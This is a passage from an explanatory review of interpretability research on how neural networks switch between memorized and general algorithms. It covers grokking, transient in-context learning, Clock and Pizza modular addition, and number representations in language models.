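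They explain this as a race between generalizing and memorizing, which they timed separately. The time to generalize is the number of epochs a network takes to reach 99% accuracy on the half of the division table it did not train on. The time to memorize is the number of epochs it takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random data of the same size in bits, which has no rule to learn.

The time to memorize depended almost entirely on how full the network would be. If f is the size of the training set divided by the network's capacity, both in bits, then

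time to memorize ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f) epochs

At f = 0.5 this gives about 3,100 epochs. Doubling the capacity lowers f to 0.25 and the time to about 190 epochs. The fit covers f from about 0.02 to 0.51 and excludes the roughly one quarter of runs that did not finish within 5,000 epochs, so it probably underestimates the time for the fullest networks.

Larger networks also generalized in fewer epochs, but the gain was smaller. Doubling the number of parameters divided the time by about 2.2. For networks that are small relative to their data, adding parameters therefore speeds up memorizing much more than generalizing. Under a second fit, which Song and Ye made to compare the two times, a network with 150,000 parameters and p = 113 would need about 900 epochs to memorize and 170 to generalize. With 250,000 parameters, both would take slightly under 100 epochs, and beyond that size memorizing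 comes first.

In these experiments, smaller networks can learn the general rule without memorizing first, while larger ones memorize and then generalize. The larger networks' size causes the memorizing stage, but they still learn the rule in fewer epochs overall. These results are hard to reconcile with the simple account in which weak networks memorize and stronger ones discover the rule.

Across the ten primes, the network size at which the two times crossed correlated strongly with the size at which consistent grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), although grokking began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing point. The crossing point also predicted the onset better than storage capacity alone. This evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because Song and Ye derived both the time to generalize and the grokking delay from the same test-accuracy curves.

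### A size limit for grokking

The two fitted laws also imply that consistent grokking should disappear for large enough primes. A larger prime means a larger table, so a network must be bigger to memorize it quickly. As the network grows, the fitted time to memorize never falls below about three epochs, while the time to generalize keeps falling. For large enough primes, any network big enough to memorize quickly also generalizes quickly, so it never memorizes the table before it generalizes. Song and Ye calculated that this happens at about p = 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

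They then tested larger primes. Three widths at 173, one at 181 and one at 191 had a delay in all ten seeds, although these primes are above the predicted limit of 168. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the widths they tried did. The region of consistent grokking narrows roughly as predicted, but it extends past 168.

The requirement that all ten seeds show a delay also makes the limit look sharper than it is. At p = 197 and width 316, eight of the ten seeds had a delay of one or two epochs and the other two had none, so this size counts as not grokking. A size where all ten seeds have a delay counts as grokking, even if the shortest delay is a single epoch. These delays are much shorter than those in Power's original experiments, which lasted tens of thousands of training steps or more.

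Cutting the training data brought consistent grokking back at p = 197. It began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table in training, 210,000 with 30%, and 110,000 with 25%. These experiments used only five seeds, but the threshold moved in the direction the race predicts, because a smaller training set takes less time to memorize.

### Where the accounts disagree

Varma's theory mostly concerns which mechanism a network should favour in the long run, which depends on efficiency, while Song and Ye's race mostly concerns which one it acquires first, which depends on speed. Varma and colleagues assumed that the general circuit is slower to learn but left open why. Song and Ye's results suggest that this assumption holds only above a certain network size. Below that size, one of Varma's three conditions is not met, so the absence of grokking is what we would expect from the simulation.

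The disagreement over small networks is harder to settle. Huang and colleagues found that their smallest networks memorized part of the data before generalizing, whereas Song and Ye report small networks with no delay. Part of the difference may come from the definition of delay. In Song and Ye's work, a delay of zero rules out a stage of complete memorization but not partial memorization. A network that memorizes 40% of its training pairs and then learns the rule never reaches 99% training accuracy through memorization, so they would record a delay of zero.

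The way Song and Ye scored accuracy may matter too. They trained with dropout, which randomly disables some of the network's internal signals, and left it on when measuring training accuracy but not test accuracy. Scoring the random-data runs without dropout made memorization appear two to fourteen times faster, with the biggest change in narrow networks. If the same is true of division, some of the zero delays would become positive.

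The main weakness of Varma's theory is its heavy dependence on weight decay, because grokking also occurs without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits. Song and Ye tested weight decay from 0 to 3. Even at zero, they found both a crossing point and an onset of consistent grokking for two of the six primes they tested, though dropout was still on and may also have restrained the network. For most widths at p = 113, the time to generalize was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the time. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports, from 356 runs, that weight decay matters less in wider networks and that more data can partly substitute for it. In Huang's account, progression needs no weight decay, because the network cannot fit its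 training data without generalizing.

Scarce data matters in all of these accounts. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) describes its effect in a single set-up. Below a critical amount of data, the network only memorized. At the critical amount, it memorized within 500 steps and generalized at about 3,500. With more data, it generalized at about step 500, almost as soon as it had memorized. Whether a network goes through a memorizing stage therefore depends on how much data it has relative to its size, and a larger size alone does not make it replace memorized answers with a general rule. With 2,600 pairs, widening Huang's networks eliminated what generalization they had.

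The experiments also rely on many passes over the same examples. Varma's networks trained on their whole training set at every step, in some runs for millions of steps. A stored answer lowers the loss only if its example comes up again, so a network that never saw an example twice would gain little from storing answers. This limits how far the results apply to language models, which train on much larger and more varied data. Larger language models do not always generalize sooner either. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on held-out grammar examples earlier than one with 130 million on most datasets.

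None of this shows that small and large networks end up with the same rule. Song and Ye tested ten trained networks, all of width 128, by removing the four to nine strongest frequencies from the weights that produce the logits. Median accuracy fell from 99.5% to 53.4%. When they kept only those frequencies, it was 94.0%. These networks clearly relied on waves to divide, much as Nanda's relied on them to add. But Song and Ye did not run this test on the narrow networks that generalized without a delay, so those may divide in another way.

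## Does training swap strategies outside modular arithmetic?

In modular arithmetic, most networks that changed mechanism moved from memorizing answers to using a general rule. The reverse change, called ungrokking, happened only after researchers removed training data. On other tasks, networks can lose a general strategy even when the data stays the same and the training loss keeps falling.

### In-context learning that fades

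In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, with no change to the network's weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on a task they could solve either this way or by recalling memorized labels. Each input showed eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, then a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also store the labels of all 1,600 characters in its weights.

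To tell the two strategies apart, the group tested the networks on characters randomly relabelled 0 or 1. Stored labels don't help on this test, so only a network that reads the labels in the input can score above 50%. Accuracy rose and then declined as the networks lost the ability to use labels they had not stored. Meanwhile, training loss kept falling and accuracy on a test of stored labels slowly increased. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak.

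Adding layers made no consistent difference. Wider networks and larger sets of characters made the decline more gradual. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as the group trained. This suggests that copying from the input is the more efficient strategy in Varma's sense, but that efficiency matters little when nothing penalizes large weights. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. They point out that natural language has many rare items, and rare items also delayed the decline in their experiments.

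### What the two strategies share

In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside a smaller network with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. They found that the network's final strategy was to recall a character's label only if that label appeared somewhere in the input, even if it was beside the wrong image. They call this strategy, which differs from pure recall, context-constrained in-weights learning, or constrained recall for short.

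This network does in-context learning in two steps. A first-layer head copies information about each image to the label that follows it. A second-layer head then finds the label whose image matches the new one and copies that label to the output. Researchers call this pair of heads an induction circuit, and it also occurs in large language models.

Constrained recall uses the same second layer, but the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself instead of the image before it. The second layer then finds the label that went with the new character during training and copies it as before.

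The group confirmed this by combining layers from different points in training. Once the second layer had formed, replacing it with its final version hardly changed the network's behaviour. When they instead held the first layer fixed from some point, behaviour stopped changing from then on, so the switch happens in the first layer.

The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the labels changed from one input to the next, so that recall was useless, the network struggled to learn. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with constrained recall. Singh and colleagues capture both the help and the competition in a toy model, which minimizes

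(error of in-context learning + μ) × error of constrained recall + α |a|² |d|²

The first-layer parts that in-context learning and constrained recall need are a and d, respectively, and both errors also depend on shared second-layer parts. The last term adds to the total when a and d are both present. In-context learning develops faster because a has fewer numbers to learn. If μ is above zero, though, in-context learning cannot bring the total to zero by itself, so d eventually grows and a shrinks away. If μ is zero, in-context learning stays.

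In the real task, μ could arise because two drawings of a character never match exactly, while the character's label is always the same. To test this, the group made one image in the input identical to the one the network had to label. With this change, in-context learning persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one.

On the original data, the two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Constrained recall first outweighed in-context learning and then replaced it. The network lost the link from each label to the image beside it, so it could no longer use new pairings. But the new algorithm kept half of the old circuit, which shows that one strategy can replace another while many of the old parts remain.

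### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K such tables, each with ten states. The input does not say which table produced it. They found four strategies:

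| Strategy | How the network predicts the next state |
|---|---|
| Counting states | By how often each state has appeared so far |
| Counting pairs | By what has followed the current state so far |
| Recognizing the table from states | By using the frequencies of states to identify a stored table |
| Recognizing the table from pairs | By using the frequencies of pairs to identify a stored table |

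After A B A C A B A, counting states gives B a probability of 2/7. Counting pairs gives it 2/3, because B has followed A two times out of three. Both methods work on tables the network wasn't trained on, though counting pairs is more accurate. The two recognition strategies fail on new tables. On tables from training, recognition from pairs does best, because identifying a table takes less text than estimating one from scratch. This strategy also works on new sequences from those tables, so the network has stored more than answers to particular inputs.

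Every network began by counting states. Its next strategy depended on K, the diversity of the training data. Below a first threshold of about 94 tables, networks switched to recognizing tables from states and then gradually from pairs. Above it, they abruptly learned to count pairs, which is a general strategy. If K was also below a second threshold, estimated at 7,000 tables, they switched to recognizing tables with enough training. Networks should keep counting pairs only above the second threshold.

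The first threshold comes from a race between a circuit that counts pairs and one that memorizes. Slowing the learning of the pair-counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorization by telling the network which table it was seeing raised it about tenfold. At 94 tables, networks that differed only in their random seed either learned to count pairs early or did not learn to within 50,000 steps.

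The second threshold seems to depend on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. Its value is an extrapolation, because no finite run can show that a network will never switch. Gibson and colleagues measured how long pair counting lasted at different values of K and found that

duration ∝ 1 / (K₂ − K)²

where K₂ is the second threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold makes the general strategy last about four times as long. A separate extrapolation, from the share of tables the networks memorized, puts the threshold nearer 5,000.

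Here too the old and new circuits overlap. In both, the first layer attends to the previous state. In the pair-counting circuit, the second layer then finds earlier occurrences of the current state, as in an induction circuit. In the recognition circuit, the second layer averages information about all the pairs into one vector, which the last MLP uses to retrieve the table. Patching this vector from one sequence into another made the network predict according to the first sequence's table.

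A larger network might give up the general strategy on a wider range of data. In a stripped-down model of the recognition circuit, reducing capacity by removing one hidden layer from the final MLP cut the second threshold tenfold. This is consistent with the slower decline in Singh's wider networks, since size could make a switch possible in more cases while delaying it in each. The stripped-down model also learned to approximate pair counting when it had a long enough vector and enough tables, so the same arrangement of parts can carry out either a memorizing algorithm or a general one.

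### An algorithm and a shortcut in the same weights

A network can also combine a general algorithm with a heuristic, a simple rule that favours certain answers but is not always right. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied this using graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. The network receives a matrix M, with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link (or are the same node) and a 0 elsewhere. Its task is to identify which pairs of nodes have a path between them.

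Multiplying M by itself solves the problem, because an entry of Mᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most k links joins the two nodes. One heuristic is to guess that two nodes are connected if each has many links. This often works on random graphs but fails when a graph has two separate clusters whose nodes all have many links.

Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 nodes were almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, they got almost none completely right. To find out why, the group analysed a simplified transformer. They proved that if its computation treats all nodes alike (and its weights are not negative), each weight matrix splits into two parts:

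W = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J

The symbol ⊗ means that W consists of blocks, each a copy of I or J scaled by an entry of P or Q. I is the identity matrix, which keeps the nodes separate, so the first part can join links into paths. J is a matrix of ones, which adds up the values for all nodes, so multiplying M by J counts each node's links. The heuristic relies on these counts.

The balance between the algorithm and the heuristic depends on which graphs the network can solve. Each attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, which triples the length of path the network can follow. A network with L layers can therefore follow paths of up to 3ᴸ links. Two layers reach nine links, just enough for a chain of ten nodes. The failed transformers had enough layers for the task, but their training data included connected graphs with longer paths. The algorithm misses connections on those graphs, so the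 heuristic lowers the loss. On disconnected graphs, the heuristic raises the loss because it predicts connections that don't exist.

In a one-layer network, both parts grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, then the heuristic part shrank. When the group removed all graphs beyond the network's reach, the algorithmic part came to make up nearly 100% of the weights, measured by their squared size. The same restriction enabled a standard two-layer transformer to solve the two-chain graphs, though the group tested that model's accuracy, not the split in its weights.

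Training on graphs that are too easy also fails. A one-layer network can follow three links, but when trained only on paths of up to two links, it did not learn to handle longer chains. This may be why adding layers to the original transformers did not help. A deeper network can follow more links, but the same training data may contain few graphs that require it to follow that many.

### Grokking in language-model pretraining

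These examples all come from small networks on artificial tasks. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports a similar transition in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained for roughly one pass over its data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

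Li et al. compared ten versions of the model saved at even intervals during pretraining. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss was low and stayed stable to the end. They measured generalization with benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, after light instruction training. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the loss on related passages had levelled off. Meanwhile, different passages came to use more similar sequences of experts, and the choice of experts became more consistent from layer to layer. Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, with absolute values between 0.92 and 0.99.

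But a low loss is weak evidence of memorization here. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can level off before the model has trained on it, in which case the model must already be generalizing from other text. The delay also depends partly on how they sorted the data. They grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them reliably, so the last groups were bound to show a late jump.

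The correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because they come from at most ten versions of one model. In chemistry, higher training loss went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect, and the rank correlation was 0.95, as large as those of the two expert measures. Two quantities that both drift during training can easily correlate this well without one explaining the other.

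More importantly, the choice of experts shows where the model processes a passage, not what algorithm it uses. The main experiments do not disable the shared experts to test whether the model still recalls the memorized passages, as Nanda's excluded loss tests the effect of removing the key frequencies. The results support the claims that benchmark scores improve late in training and that a statistic tracks this improvement, but they don't establish a change of mechanism.

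### Near-perfect accuracy from many small rules

A model can reach very high accuracy without using a compact algorithm. In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. OthelloGPT, a transformer, learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that it was never given the rules or shown the board.

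In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the top prediction of a GPT model trained on synthetic Othello games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games cannot easily explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when training excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* found evidence of many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, though it could not rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm that applies the same trapping rule everywhere. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes one neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal, and interventions confirmed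 that the network uses them. Researchers have also found heuristics in language models' arithmetic.

Longer training might still produce something more compact, but a comment on the heuristics report argues that the network may already be close to the best its architecture allows. A transformer has no loop that could run one rule over every square, so a general rule might need as many parts as a separate rule for each position. The rules are also imperfect. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) found that the total probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves, a stricter measure than whether its top prediction is legal, rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

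The chess network Leela seems to rely on more than local rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it represents its own best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on them.

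## Do equally accurate networks use the same algorithm?

To attribute a difference between two networks to capability, we need to know how much networks vary when they do a task equally well. Modular addition is a good first case because researchers have analyzed the internals of many networks that do it perfectly.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention, like Nanda's network. In the other, every position attended equally to all positions, so attention could only add vectors. Both reached 100% accuracy and placed the numbers around circles.

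Zhong et al. concluded that the network with ordinary attention uses Nanda's rotation algorithm, which they call the Clock. The Clock adds the angles of the two numbers. They concluded that the other network uses a different algorithm, the Pizza, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers' points on the circle.

A 12-hour clock face shows why the midpoint is useful. All pairs that add up to 2 on the clock have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre. The midpoints of 12 and 2 and of 11 and 3 lie between the centre and the 1, and those of 9 and 5 and of 8 and 6 lie between the centre and the 7. Pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on the line from 2 to 8, and every other sum has its own line. To add two numbers, the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

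Because the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, the network has to treat the two sides alike. Absolute values do this, and MLP neurons can easily produce them. One way uses the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The line for a + b has the angle t = w(a+b)/2, so doubling t gives the angle of the sum. The trained networks used a more complicated version of this step. The Clock instead requires multiplication, which attention can perform.

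| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the two points by | Adding their angles | Finding their midpoint |
| Needs | Multiplication | Absolute values |
| Logit for answer c, per frequency | cos(w(a+b−c)) | \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| × cos(w(a+b−c)) |
| Gradient symmetricity in the example network | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance in the example network | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The extra factor in the Pizza's logit is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which drops to zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, 10 and 4 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 9 and 3, so the midpoint can't distinguish the first pair's sum, 2, from the second's, 12. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get weak scores. Using several circles compensates for this, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.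 The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle left, 91.4% with three and 100% with six, while the Clock network needed only three for 100%.

The last two rows of the table give the tests Zhong and colleagues use to distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to a small change in the vector for a with how it responds to the same change in the vector for b. The two responses are identical in a network that uses only the sum of the vectors, whereas in the Clock the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. Distance irrelevance measures how much the logit for the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of its variation among all pairs. A low value means the difference largely determines the logit, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor.

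To find out when each algorithm appears, the group trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention used the Pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention used the Clock, with a sharp boundary between them. Some networks near the boundary may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to use the Clock, so two networks near the boundary that differed only in width could use different algorithms and both be perfectly accurate.

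Many networks used neither algorithm. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular number representations, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

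### One family of solutions

Modular addition is one of a larger class of tasks that involve combining two elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Moving a clock's hour hand by whole numbers of hours is one example. Another is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the order of the two operations matters, unlike in addition. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained MLPs and transformers to combine the elements of seven groups, using four random seeds for each.

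They explain all these networks by a generalization of the rotation algorithm. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network converts a and b into their matrices M(a) and M(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by

trace of M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the correct answer, the last matrix undoes the first two and the trace is at its maximum. On a clock, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), which is Nanda's cosine again.

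A group has several basic sets of matrices, just as a clock has several frequencies, and a network can use any combination of them. The group of rearrangements of five objects has six useful sets. The simplest consists of single numbers that record only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the largest consists of 6 × 6 matrices. One network relied on the simplest set and a set of 4 × 4 matrices, and its loss was 0.0000024. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the products of the 4 × 4 matrices from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from guessing.

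That combination was the most common among 50 networks that differed only in their random seed, but some used other sets or more of them. None used the 6 × 6 set. Transformers had more parameters than MLPs but consistently used fewer sets. The networks also did not reliably learn the most efficient option. Of the two sets that use 4 × 4 matrices, they less often learned the one that performs better for the same total size of weights. The pressure towards efficient circuits that Varma and colleagues described therefore does not determine which member of the family a network learns.

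Chughtai et al. call this result weak universality, meaning that the networks share general principles but apply them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Their results count against strong universality, the idea that similarly trained networks learn the same circuits.

Even the shared algorithm is in dispute. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects, but concluded that neurons instead sort rearrangements into classes called cosets. One such class contains all the rearrangements that move an object from place 5 to place 1. A combined rearrangement does this if one step moves the object from place 5 to some place k and the other moves it from k to place 1. The neuron receives one value from each step, and the two values cancel if and only if both steps involve the same k. With 25 such facts, one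 for each pair of starting and finishing places, a network can identify any of the 120 rearrangements of five objects.

Both groups supported their accounts with interventions. Stander and colleagues report that it took extensive effort to find out why the two groups disagreed, and conclude that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation even on a task this simple.

### A common abstract algorithm

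McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one procedure. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers satisfy each condition, but only 10 satisfies both.

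The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors (here 91 = 7 × 13), and a prime such as 59 has none. McCracken et al. propose that networks use an approximate version of the theorem. At one frequency, a neuron responds when the answer is in a certain region of the circle. Many candidates fall in that region, and the other frequencies narrow them down, as in Nanda's network.

This procedure needs few frequencies. The group modelled the logits as a sum of cosines with m randomly chosen frequencies. They proved that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the highest possible score if

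m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a 90% probability and a lead of 10%, the formula gives six frequencies, close to the five in Nanda's main network. For a modulus a hundred times larger it gives nine. In trained Clock, Pizza and MLP networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues also tested the description inside the networks, and in MLPs with up to four layers they could replace every neuron with a fitted sum of waves and keep 100% accuracy. Fits to the later layers of deeper transformers also needed waves in a + b. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned number representations used all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding a layer or learned representations reduced this to a handful, for reasons that remain unexplained. The researchers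 leave open whether the single-layer MLPs without learned representations learn something significantly different. They have also not tested groups between the extremes of clock arithmetic and rearrangements.

They present their abstract algorithm as a template that different circuits can fill in, and compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. Their claim is therefore compatible with Zhong's, since two networks can both narrow down the answer one frequency at a time while one multiplies and the other takes midpoints.

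Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, and deny that the networks differ in this way. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and looked at the inputs to the neurons that share a frequency. These inputs would lie on a circle if the Clock network had already added the angles, but in both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do. The group proved that the inputs fill a disc if each neuron receives one wave in a and one in b, with equal shifts. If the shifts are independent, the inputs instead form a doughnut-shaped surface, which the group found in an MLP that received the two numbers side by side. The Clock cannot arise under the group's assumptions, which they report that trained networks almost always satisfy.

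If they are right, the second step of Nanda's account needs correcting, because the MLP would perform a computation that Nanda attributes to attention. Nanda's ablations would still show that the network depends on its key frequencies. But networks that share a shape at this stage can still have logits that depend differently on the inputs. Zhong's two tests measure this dependence, and they gave very different values for the Clock and Pizza networks, so any description that covers both has to allow for the difference.

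Suppose a weaker model adds with the Pizza algorithm and a stronger one with the Clock algorithm. The algorithm is conserved under McCracken's description but replaced under Zhong's. Which description is better depends on what we want to predict. McCracken's more abstract description predicts how many frequencies a network needs, but only Zhong's finer one predicts that a Pizza network with a single circle will fail on numbers nearly opposite each other on that circle. We therefore need the finer description to predict whether a stronger model will make the same kinds of mistakes.

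### Numbers inside language models

Language models also represent numbers with Fourier features, although they aren't trained specifically on modular addition. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals in the vectors that models assign to number tokens. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, and older methods that only assign a vector to each word. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks, perhaps because round numbers are common.

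A peak does not guarantee that a number's remainder can be identified from its vector. To test whether it could be, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the remainder and scored it from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). They compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, after training both on the same 10 billion tokens. For remainders modulo 10, the classifier scored 85 on the transformer and stayed at chance on the LSTM, although the LSTM had the larger peak. The peak shows that the vectors for numbers ending in 3 differ on average from those for numbers ending in 4, but the two sets still overlap if the vectors within each are scattered widely enough.

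Changes to the training text separated the two properties again. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurred overall, the peaks remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. When they kept sequences of numbers intact but moved them into unrelated passages, its score fell from 85 to 29. Separable remainders therefore depend partly on which numbers occur with which words. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, also affected the score. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised the transformer's score from 72 to 85 but slightly lowered that of another design. Under the right conditions, scores were nearly perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10 in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

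The group then trained transformers with 300 million parameters only on addition. Their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gave each number up to 999 its own token and split longer numbers into blocks of three digits. The numbers had up to nine digits, so the models had to add block by block. If the last blocks are 700 and 600, the model must write 300, the sum modulo 1,000, and carry 1. With both optimizers, these models learned the same peaks and nearly perfectly separable remainders for periods 2, 5 and 10.

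When every number and every sum fitted into a single token, no sum wrapped around, so the task did not require the models to learn remainders. Those trained with Muon had peaks at unrelated frequencies. With AdamW, the result depended on the random seed, and one of the two models never generalized to new sums, so it is not an example of an equally accurate network that works differently. The periods also depended on the number base. Training in base 15 gave separable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, while base 16 gave peaks at arbitrary frequencies and no separable remainders.

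Some of the apparent agreement between language models therefore comes from the text and tokenizer they share. Fu and colleagues warn that researchers have inferred too much from Fourier peaks alone. This warning applies less to Nanda's network, where ablation showed that the frequencies matter. Describing the number vectors in language models cannot show whether the models use these features to add.

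### Do stronger models come to represent the world alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as neural networks improve, they represent data in increasingly similar ways, even when some train on images and others on text. They think the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they liken to Plato's ideal forms.

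To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten pictures belonged to the ten captions. The overlap was larger for language models that were better at predicting text.

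Later tests have weakened the evidence. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison on sets of up to a million pairs and found a weaker trend with language performance. As the sets grew, the overlap among a fixed number of neighbours collapsed, which suggests that the models share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that part of this collapse is due to the size of the set, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are much closer to the original item, which makes the test stricter. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adjusted the scores by comparing them with those for randomly paired inputs. After this adjustment, comparisons of neighbours still supported the hypothesis, but measures of overall similarity gave it little support. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) suggests that the link with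 performance is specific to neighbour overlap.

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for such similarity. The researchers built pairs of artificial languages that share their higher-level grammar but have different words and low-level rules. The best way to predict the next token is to infer the hidden structure from the text so far, then work back down to particular words. Transformers trained on these languages represented a sentence and its translation most similarly in their middle layers, where the theory places the shared structure. This held even for two models that had each seen only one of the languages. The theory also explains why similarity grows with training, since a model with too little data recovers only the lower, language-specific rules.

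Convergence would then be a natural result of learning the same structure well, but the algorithms could still differ. Two algorithms can predict the next token in the artificial languages. Both infer the hidden structure in the same way, but one then works back down level by level, while the other does this in a single final step. Doshi and colleagues found trained transformers that matched either one, depending on the amount of data and how often the data mixed the two languages. Two models could therefore have much the same information in their middle layers but turn it into an answer differently.

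*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related objection that correlations between two models' internal values do not show what those values represent. It suggests that researchers examine how the models use the values in a task.

The circles in modular addition show that neighbour overlap does not reliably indicate whether two networks use the same algorithm. If a Clock network and a Pizza network both place the numbers on a circle with frequency 17, every number has the same neighbours in both, although on Zhong's account the two networks add differently. Two Pizza networks modulo 59 use the same algorithm, but their nearest neighbours do not overlap if one has a circle of frequency 17 and the other a circle of frequency 3. The nearest neighbours of 5, for example, are 12 and 57 in the first network and 25 and 44 in the second.

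## How do language models add two numbers?

Several groups have tested whether language models use the waves in their number vectors to add, by tracing the calculation and altering it partway through. The groups variously report that the models apply many small rules, rotate numbers on circles or work digit by digit.

The task depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, has a single token for every whole number up to 999. To complete "226 - 68 =", it must produce the whole answer, 158, in one forward pass. Models that give each digit its own token write the answer from left to right, so they must account for a carry into a digit before writing the digits to its right.

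### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) mainly studied how Llama 3 8B adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides numbers up to 300. It used activation patching between pairs of problems, such as 21 + 17 and 226 − 68, to find the parts of the model that changed the answer most.

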